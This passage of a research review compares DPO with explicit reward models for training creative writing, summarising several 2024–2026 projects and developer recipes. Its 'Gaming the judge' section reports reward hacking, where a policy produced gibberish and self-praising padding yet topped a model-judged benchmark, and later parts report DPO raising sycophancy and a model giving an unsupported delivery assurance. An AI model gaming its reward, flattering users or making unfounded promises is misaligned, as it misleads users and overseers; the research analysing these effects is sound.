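The gains are only 2 to 5 points, but the critiques also improved the reasoning. On a general dataset, 17% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 26% without the bonus. GPT-5.5 classified critiques as reliable or unreliable by comparing them with human-written ones.

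The ability to learn from explanations of preferences is a clearer advantage for explicit reward models than any difference between classifiers and generative models. Standard DPO trains only on preference labels, so it cannot use these explanations. A generative reward model can learn from them and apply the same criteria to poems that nobody has reviewed.

An explicit reward model may not be needed to benefit from training on stories, because DPO could learn from the same stories. *Beyond Correctness* says that the gap between its reward models "challenges the direct preference optimization paradigm", but it didn't test a DPO-trained implicit reward, and its weakest results came from the explicit classifiers that RLHF normally uses. Researchers could test this directly on LitBench by training an implicit reward on the same stories as the classifier and checking whether it matches the classifier's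 78%.

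## Training models to write better stories and prose

Five projects from 2025 and 2026 trained models for creative writing and describe their methods in enough detail to compare. Two trained offline on fixed preference pairs with versions of DPO, and three used reinforcement learning against a generative reward model. All five report improvements over their starting models, but none trained the same model both ways on the same pairs.

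### Reddit stories, with no reward model in the loss

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on stories from r/WritingPrompts, also the source of LitBench. They fine-tuned each model on the stories, then ran DPO on pairs in which the chosen story usually had at least five more upvotes. They also tried ORPO. Unlike Fein and colleagues, they didn't adjust the pairs for length or posting time, so some chosen stories probably got more upvotes because they were longer or posted earlier.

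Preference training often leaves a model writing much the same story every time. To counter this, Chung and colleagues multiplied the DPO loss on each pair by a weight δ:

$$-\delta(y_c)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_c) - \hat{r}(y_r)\big)$$

The weight depends on how far the chosen story is from the other stories written for the same prompt, in meaning, style or both. The method converts each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and averages that embedding's distances from the others. It then rescales these averages so that the most typical story gets a weight of 0 and the weights for a prompt average 1.

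If three stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their weights are 0, 0.75 and 2.25. A pair won by the most unusual story counts three times as much as a pair won by the middle one, and a pair won by the most typical story doesn't count. At least half of the prompts had only two stories. For those prompts, both stories get a weight of 1, so training is ordinary DPO.

Training used no explicit reward model, but most of the evaluation did. Chung and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to predict a story's upvotes, then used it to score four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. It was trained on votes from the same forum as the DPO policies, so it may share any biases they learned from those votes. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the real votes on unseen stories, and Chung and colleagues warn that it might miss fine differences in quality.

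This judge rated ordinary DPO above fine-tuning alone, but variety stayed the same or fell. Weighting the pairs increased variety, usually with little or no loss of quality. The best weighted Llama model came close to GPT-4o on quality and to the human stories on variety. Even the ordinary DPO models wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because they had trained on several human stories for each prompt. The training data may therefore affect variety more than DPO does.

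People also compared sets of four stories by different models. The table shows how often they chose each side, leaving out undecided cases.

| Comparison | Has the best story | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The judges were five of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written which set. They read summaries because comparing eight full stories at once would have been too demanding. A summary keeps the plot but loses the voice, rhythm and imagery, so these figures don't measure the quality of the prose. The lead in quality over ordinary DPO wasn't statistically significant. The percentages and significance levels are consistent with about 50 comparisons per row, which is too few to detect a modest difference.

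Some of the weighted model's extra variety may come from ignoring the prompt. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," GPT-4o wrote four stories, all about someone struggling with a new position of power. The weighted model wrote about a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, but also about a child who goes diving and discovers that the family hunts sea spirits.

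### Weighting pairs by creativity

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) weight the DPO loss more broadly, by a sum of four scores for the chosen response in each pair: diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. The pairs come from a collection of over 200,000 responses that people wrote in psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object. Each response was rated by at least two people. The researchers built 42,058 pairs from the English responses, with the more creative response as the chosen one.

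An explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B, can supply the quality score. The score affects only how much a pair counts, because the human ratings already determine which response is better.

The other scores are crude. Surprise measures how improbable a response is according to another language model, so a random string of letters would score very highly. Novelty measures how much the average distance in meaning between a response's words differs from the average for that prompt, so a response whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel.

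These flaws do limited harm in offline training because the scores apply only to responses that people wrote and raters preferred. The policy's own responses aren't scored during training, so it can't get a higher score by writing gibberish.

Ismayilzada and colleagues report that, in both automated and human evaluations, their models' outputs were more novel, diverse and surprising than those of GPT-4o and the same models trained with ordinary DPO, while quality remained high. The automated scores cover the same qualities as the training weights, so the human evaluation is better evidence. Only the poems and metaphors came close to literary writing, as the other test tasks included completing sentences and proposing designs.

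Other researchers change what DPO compares. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects pairs in which the chosen response is good and unusual, which requires some measure of quality before training. When Chung and colleagues tried it on their stories, it tended to score slightly higher than their own method on quality and lower on variety. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares groups of responses, because a single story can't show whether a model's stories vary. It reports better fiction than with ordinary DPO.

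*Weaver* (2024) asked professional writers and editors to set out principles of good writing. It then altered good responses to break a principle, and ran DPO with the original as the chosen response and the altered version as the rejected one. This uses expert judgement without an explicit reward model. Each pair illustrates a particular principle, but the method can only teach principles that the experts could put into words.

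### Learning from screenwriters

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose the better story passage in each of over 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then made its own choice for each pair and explained it. The researchers kept about 1,400 explanations where Gemini agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which passage came first, and fine-tuned a generative reward model on them. Reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, and on additional pairs where several language models agreed, further improved the model's verdicts. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the data people labelled, because an appendix describes the preference labels as machine annotations.

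On 500 new pairs, the best version of the reward model agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time. A sequence classifier of the same size agreed with them 54.1% of the time, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance.

The researchers then used the generative reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a large body of fiction. Given character profiles, the plot so far and an outline, the Qwen model wrote several versions of the next passage. One version served as a reference, and the reward model scored each of the others +1 if it was better and −1 if it was worse. GRPO made the versions that scored +1 more likely. Human readers compared the resulting stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

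| Trained model compared with | Preferred | Tie | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its fine-tuned starting model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same kind of model, trained against the classifier | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The readers' judgements are better evidence than a score from a model that resembles the reward. But the paper doesn't report whether the readers were professionals or knew which model had written each story. Some passages may also have won because they contradicted their outline or characters less often, rather than because their prose was better.

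The comparison in the middle row changes two things, because the full system also gives more weight to confident failures and uncertain successes during training. In a separate comparison that changed only the reward model, readers preferred stories from the model trained with the generative one 62.7% of the time. Training with a reward model that could predict screenwriters' choices therefore produced better stories than training with one that barely could. Li and colleagues did not train a model with DPO on the same pairs, so their results can't show whether an explicit reward model was necessary.

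### Gaming the judge

Over-optimisation is often called reward hacking when a policy exploits a flaw in the reward model. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. Qwen3-32B-Base was trained against a sequence classifier without first being fine-tuned, and its responses degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish.

The same policy scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. Every other model in the comparison scored lower, including DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. But another reward model, trained on human preferences for the company's own test requests, gave the policy a low score. A high score from one model judge is not enough to show that a policy writes well, or even that its writing makes sense.

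The classifier also encouraged padding. In a typical response from this policy, 22% of the text praised the response itself or explained how it met the request. When Jia and colleagues used a generative reward model instead, that share fell below 5% and responses were 31% shorter.

However, the generative model was the less accurate judge. On two sets of Chinese writing pairs, it chose correctly 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the classifier, which had much more training data. The Skywork reward model that Ismayilzada and colleagues used for quality scored about 56% on both. Accuracy on ordinary responses evidently doesn't show how a reward model will score the strange ones that a policy produces when it is trained to score highly. The type of reward model may not fully explain the difference between the two runs, which also used different versions of the training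 algorithm.

When training began from a model that the company had already fine-tuned, the choice of reward model made much less difference. Human evaluators compared responses to 166 requests:

| Model trained with the generative reward model, compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its fine-tuned starting model | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| The same model, trained against the classifier | 28 | 120 | 18 |

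The improvement over the starting model is clear. The evaluators saw no difference between the two reward models in 72% of cases, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 28 to 18 nearly one time in five. The generative reward model was much better at preventing a collapse than at improving writing that was already competent.

### Penalties for length and planning

*UniCreative* uses fixed rules to try to prevent similar problems. It trains Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against its criteria-writing reward model. The reward model compares each response with another by the same policy and gives it +2 for a win or −2 for a loss. One rule subtracts 5 if the policy writes a plan before a short piece, such as a poem, or doesn't write one before a long piece. Another subtracts up to 5 if a short piece is too long or a long piece is too short.

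The penalties can outweigh quality. A winning poem that begins with a plan gets 2 − 5 = −3, while a losing poem without one gets −2, so training makes the worse poem more likely. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding padding, but it shows that an explicit reward isn't necessarily based mainly on judgements about the writing.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. In literature and art, one of the benchmark's six subject areas, it rose from 73.7 to 80.8. On short Chinese greetings, the share of responses rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%.

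These scores are weak evidence about human taste because the tests resemble the training. WritingBench's judge also writes criteria for each request before applying them, and some training prompts came from the benchmark's own method for creating prompts. The reward model had learned from preferences in the same greetings dataset. The main results include no ratings by human readers or comparison with DPO, and Jia and colleagues' gibberish result is another reason to be cautious about WritingBench.

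### Why the writing becomes uniform

Both approaches reduce variety, as their shared objective would suggest. At β = 0.1, the value Chung and colleagues used for DPO, even a slight preference among readers can lead a policy to write the same kind of opening almost every time.

Preference training isn't the only reason language models write more predictably than professional writers. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) finds a roughly twofold gap in uncertainty between writers and base models, which haven't yet been trained on instructions or preferences. Instruction tuning widened the gap, from 2.21 to 3.90 for Gemma 3 4B on one measure. The gap correlated only modestly with writing quality, so making a model less predictable won't necessarily make it a better writer.

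*Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows one family of models through fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and describes how the models' fiction narrows in theme, emotion and style. This design can help locate the stage where variety disappears. It can't compare DPO with RLHF, because the reinforcement learning came after DPO and rewarded checkable answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which RLHF reduced variety compared with fine-tuning alone.

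Reward-based training can encourage variety directly. One method described in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so a good but typical response gets a low reward. Unlike Chung and colleagues' weights, which apply only to stories already in the dataset, this reward applies to what the policy currently writes, so it can penalise a new habit as soon as it appears. However, the policy can exploit the diversity score as well as the quality score. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) adds further pre-training on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning, because the success of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do.

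Measures of variety can miss that stories follow the same formula. Two stories can differ in setting, characters and vocabulary, and so have quite different embeddings, while both begin with a mysterious message and end in quiet acceptance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined emotional arcs and types of opening, and found that models lost variety in both even after training designed to preserve it.

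### The missing comparison

None of the five projects tested this directly by having readers blindly compare stories from an offline DPO model with stories from a copy trained against a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs.

| Project | Offline DPO on its preference pairs | Policy trained against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Yes | Pilot runs only, without published results |
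| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues | No | Yes |
| *UniCreative* | No | Yes |

Chung and colleagues came closest when they tried PPO on the Reddit stories, but their pilot runs "did not pan out". They mention that PPO is difficult to train with and that it is hard to build a robust reward model for subjective writing. DPO was easier to get working on that dataset, but a well-tuned PPO run might have done as well or better, since tuning made a large difference to PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments.

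An 8-billion-parameter model trained with weighted DPO beat GPT-4o by 68% to 24%, and a 72-billion-parameter model trained against a reward model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 59.1% to 25.4%. These win rates can't be used to compare the two training methods, because the opponents, tasks and readers were all different, and one group of readers saw only summaries.

A direct test would also need more readings than these projects collected. Telling a 55% win rate from an even split, with a margin of error of 5 points, takes nearly 400 independent comparisons. The readers would need to read full stories, because they can't judge voice from a summary. A third copy of the model, trained with iterative DPO on fresh, human-labelled stories, would help show whether any advantage came from the reward model or from the fresh stories.

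## What model developers use in practice

Model developers have had to choose a training method without the direct test described above. Several that publish their methods chose DPO, and companies that sell fine-tuning recommend it for tone and style. However, the published recipes usually include an explicit judge at another stage, and developers mostly cite cost, stability and benchmark scores as their reasons for using DPO.

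### Llama 3

Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. It also states that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

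Meta's result agrees with what can be inferred about IFEval from Ivison and colleagues' scores, though Meta gives no figures for its comparison. IFEval tests only whether a model follows explicit rules, so Meta's choice isn't evidence that DPO produced better prose.

Meta also kept its reward model when it used DPO. Before each round of DPO, Meta generated between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt with the current model, used the reward model to select the best, and fine-tuned the current model on those responses. Meta also used the reward model to filter the fine-tuning data, counting examples with scores in the top quarter as high quality. A Llama model rated the same data separately, with tone and presentation among the criteria for general English. The two models' ratings often differed, so Meta kept any example that either rated highly.

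For Llama 3, people compared responses from two different models and rated the better one as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta then discarded the pairs in the two weakest categories, both for DPO and for the reward model. Because neither method trained on slight preferences, Llama 3 can't show which one learns them better. Some of the remaining preferences may still have depended on style.

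Meta also simplified how the reward model learned. Llama 2's reward model was trained with a margin, which required a larger gap between two responses' scores when raters preferred one more strongly. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew. But annotators could also edit the response they preferred to improve it, so some of the training data ranked three responses, with the edited version first. The edited and original versions are the kind of close pair that worked well for D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

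Meta repeated the whole process six times, collecting new human preferences in each round. It trained the reward model on all the preference data so far, but ran DPO mainly on the latest data, which came from the best models of the previous rounds. This is closer to iterative DPO with human raters than to standard offline DPO, so it avoids some of the problems with old responses. Few developers could afford to collect that many human labels.

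Meta changed the DPO loss in two ways to address problems described earlier. It excluded formatting tokens shared by the chosen and rejected responses, after finding that they could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. It also added a fine-tuning term, with a weight of 0.2, to keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

Meta handled some aspects of style without preference training. It used rules to remove or change responses with too many emojis or exclamation marks, and limited the share of examples containing phrases such as "I apologize". In later rounds, it gave the model written instructions about tone and formatting, then used the reward model to choose among the responses.

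### Tülu 3 and models that reuse its data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and code as well as its models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model gets a reward only if a check confirms that its answer is correct, so this stage suits mathematics and precise instructions but not tone.

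DPO is the stage where Tülu 3 learns from preferences about open-ended answers. A language model judges pairs of responses, comparing those from the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model with those from other models. The data is partly on-policy because some responses come from the model that DPO then trains, but the responses don't change during training.

Other developers can reuse Tülu 3's preference pairs, but they lose the advantage of training on their own model's responses. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) describes training Moxin with Tülu 3's preference data and DPO settings. Tülu 3's on-policy responses were off-policy for Moxin because Moxin had not generated them.

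The institute's next family, OLMo 2, also went through DPO and then RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that the 32-billion-parameter version needed no reward model for RLVR after a switch to GRPO. RLVR takes its rewards from checkable answers, so this doesn't show that reward models are unnecessary for judging prose.

### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which covers the institute's next family of models, describes DPO mainly as a way to improve ability, whereas earlier work had treated it as a way to match human preferences. For Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, the institute used delta learning to build preference pairs for 200,000 prompts. The chosen response always came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion.

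The researchers relied on the larger model usually giving the better response, so no person or model compared the two. They made the difference in quality as large as they could. On ten benchmarks, the larger Qwen model averaged 83.2 and the smaller one 35.1. DPO raised the score of a development version of Olmo 3 from 70.3 to 72.9, while further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 64.5. This is a good use of DPO, but few pairs made this way compare two competent answers.

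Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without the long reasoning, uses a wider mixture. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. Ettinger and colleagues found that the first two kinds complemented each other. They also adjusted response lengths in the data to encourage concise answers.

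DPO on this mixture had the unintended effect of making the 7-billion-parameter model more sycophantic. Its tendency to go along with what a user says more than doubled, and persisted through reinforcement learning. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training on only the delta-learning pairs. The judge may have screened out some sycophantic answers, but the difference could also come from the responses themselves, which are not the same in the two sets. In either case, the model learned this manner of responding from data that was not about agreement.

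After DPO, Olmo 3 Think is trained with reinforcement learning that uses an explicit judge for general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the prompts. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, scores each response between 0 and 1, sometimes using a reference answer. Programs check answers in mathematics, code and precise instruction following. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise instructions, the model followed them better but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on the full mixture avoided this, and they credit the judge with keeping the chat responses well formed.

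Human taste enters this recipe mostly at the end of a stage. The researchers ran "vibe tests", in which they asked each candidate version of the model a set of questions and read the answers. They used their impressions, along with the benchmarks, to choose which version to keep. These tests can catch an unpleasant style, but they select among finished models and add no information to the training about which sentences were good.

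### What the DPO stage adds

The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores after each stage for four models from these two families. AlpacaEval 2 is the main test of open-ended chat in the Olmo 3 evaluations.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
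| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO produced nearly all the improvement in every row, so it does more than remove plain errors in mathematics or code. But each DPO stage also introduced new data, and a language model judged the results, so the gains don't show that DPO is the best way to learn from preferences.

The last row also shows that later training can undo some of DPO's effects. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 35.2% to 67.8%, but lowered its AlpacaEval score by 9.9 points. If a finished model writes flat prose, DPO may not be the cause.

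Ettinger and colleagues tested the same reinforcement learning without prior DPO, running it for 1,000 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Stages of training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| All three | 74.1 |

DPO was therefore still useful when reinforcement learning followed it. The model trained without DPO scored slightly higher on two of the ten benchmarks, and each score comes from a single run. None of the ten measures prose quality, but the researchers also report that the model trained with DPO kept its lead on AlpacaEval.

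This ablation shows only that DPO and reinforcement learning contribute different things, because the reinforcement learning used different prompts and mostly checkable answers. It doesn't test replacing DPO with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs.

### Developers who train against a reward model

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA trained explicit reward models on human preferences, then used them to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with REINFORCE Leave One Out (RLOO), an online method similar to GRPO. It chose RLOO because earlier work had found it substantially better than DPO and PPO with similar preference data and reward models.

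With an English reward model, the score for creative tasks on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, rose from 55.5 to 65.0, a larger gain than in any other category except coding. A weaker reward model, trained on multilingual data, raised the creative score to only 58.7, so the gain depended on the quality of the reward model.

These results are promising for reward models, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* didn't train a DPO model for comparison. It relies on the earlier work to favour RLOO over DPO, and RLOO, unlike offline DPO, also trains on fresh responses. We therefore can't tell from NVIDIA's results how much of the gain comes from the explicit reward model.

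NVIDIA has also used a compromise, the reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) described earlier. Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* explains that RPO is a version of DPO weighted by a reward model, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron model went through two rounds of fine-tuning and four of preference training.

Developers of image generators now tend to combine DPO with GRPO. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviews ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that developers have settled on this combination for the final stage of training. GRPO needs a score for every image, so these developers have not replaced explicit judgements with DPO. Images and prose may call for different methods, but the reports are evidence that developers can use both.

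### Where the judge went

The language-model recipes differ most in how they produce their preference pairs:

| Recipe | What decides the better response | Where the responses come from | What follows DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Human annotators | Recent versions of the model | Another round, up to six |
| Tülu 3 | A language model | The model itself and other models | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
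| Olmo 3 Think | A rule that the larger model wins | Two Qwen models | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and judged chat |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | The same rule for nearly half the pairs, a GPT model for nearly half | Other models | Reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable tasks |

Llama 3 and Tülu 3 both use an explicit judge to prepare training data instead of including one in the loss function. In Llama 3, a reward model is used to select the responses that the model learns to imitate before DPO begins. In Tülu 3, the judge's labels determine which response DPO will favour. Either judge's preferences and errors can therefore affect the policy, even though neither judge scores it during DPO. If Tülu 3's judge can't distinguish a fresh image from a cliché, DPO can't learn the difference from its labels.

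Olmo 3 fits this pattern less well. Its delta-learning pairs need no judge, and its judge for open-ended chat supplies a reward directly during reinforcement learning. All these recipes use DPO as one stage among several, so they can't show how well a model would learn style from DPO alone.

### What companies tell their customers

Xiao and colleagues preferred RLHF for open-ended tasks, but OpenAI gives almost the opposite advice to businesses that fine-tune a model for their own use. Its *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) says that DPO excels when quality is subjective and criteria such as tone, style and clarity matter. For tasks with measurable feedback, it recommends reinforcement fine-tuning, which scores each response with a grader or reward model.

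The guide illustrates this with a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp, that wants a cheerful customer-service assistant. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of replies, with instructions to make the chosen ones "outrageously friendly" and the rejected ones terse, with no empathy or politeness. OpenAI trained the same model on 400 of the pairs and kept 50 for validation and 50 for testing. GPT-4.1 then graded the enthusiasm of the trained model's replies from 0 to 4, and the average rose by 0.45 from 2.525.

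OpenAI's demonstration shows that DPO can move a model towards an obvious tone. It doesn't test whether DPO can capture nuanced judgements, because the cheerful replies are easy to tell from the others and the grading instructions reward emojis and exclamation marks. OpenAI didn't compare DPO with another method. Training may not have been necessary, since the same model had written the cheerful replies when asked to. OpenAI presents the data as an example of how the process works and advises customers to collect their own.

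The guide prints one example of a trained reply, in which the content changed along with the tone. A customer asks whether an order can still get faster delivery. The original model answers that this depends on the store's policies, while the DPO model says there is a good chance. Neither has any information about the store, so a business might like the friendlier tone but not the unsupported assurance.

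The guide is also inconsistent about β, recommending a value around 1 as a starting point for most uses but setting it to 0.1 in its own example. At 0.1, even a slight preference can remove most of a model's variety, as the example of the spare and lush openings showed.

OpenAI's reference guide to DPO also recommends the method for chat messages with "the right tone and style", without citing results. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. New users can't join, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on 14 January.

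Other companies give similar advice. Microsoft describes DPO as lighter and faster than RLHF and "equally effective at alignment", and recommends it for tasks with no clearly correct answer. Microsoft (2026) lists style, tone and brand voice among DPO's best uses. Fireworks AI's *Preference Optimization with DPO or ORPO* recommends either method for the same purpose. Together AI considers DPO most effective for refining a model that already works.

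This advice makes sense because, as Microsoft points out, many businesses already hold preference data from user logs or from tests of two versions of a product. It is also easier to show which of two greetings customers liked than to write a grader that scores every possible greeting. These are good reasons to train on pairs, but they don't establish that DPO learns more from the pairs than an explicit reward model would, since a business could fit one to the same data.

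### Cost and secrecy

Reinforcement learning can take much more computing time than DPO. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 processors on each job, or at most about 1,150 processor-hours per job. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the researchers later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 processors, which took about 113,000 processor-hours.

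Most of the cost of reinforcement learning came from generating long responses, and the part of the system that updates the model spent 75% of its time waiting for them. Iterative DPO with fresh responses would therefore also be expensive. Instability added to the cost of reinforcement learning by wasting at least a day in the first five days. Initial cluster problems also stretched the DPO stage over several days.

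A developer could reasonably accept slightly worse writing to avoid the expense of PPO. Hamish Ivison worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which use DPO, although his earlier comparison had slightly favoured PPO. The two recipes also come from the same institute and share data and methods, so they aren't independent evidence for DPO.

The published recipes may not be typical of the strongest models. Lambert and colleagues reported in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from anonymous models, had released its post-training data. Developers of successful models also gave limited information about their code and methods. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a model's style came from DPO, a reward model, instructions to annotators or examples by professional writers.
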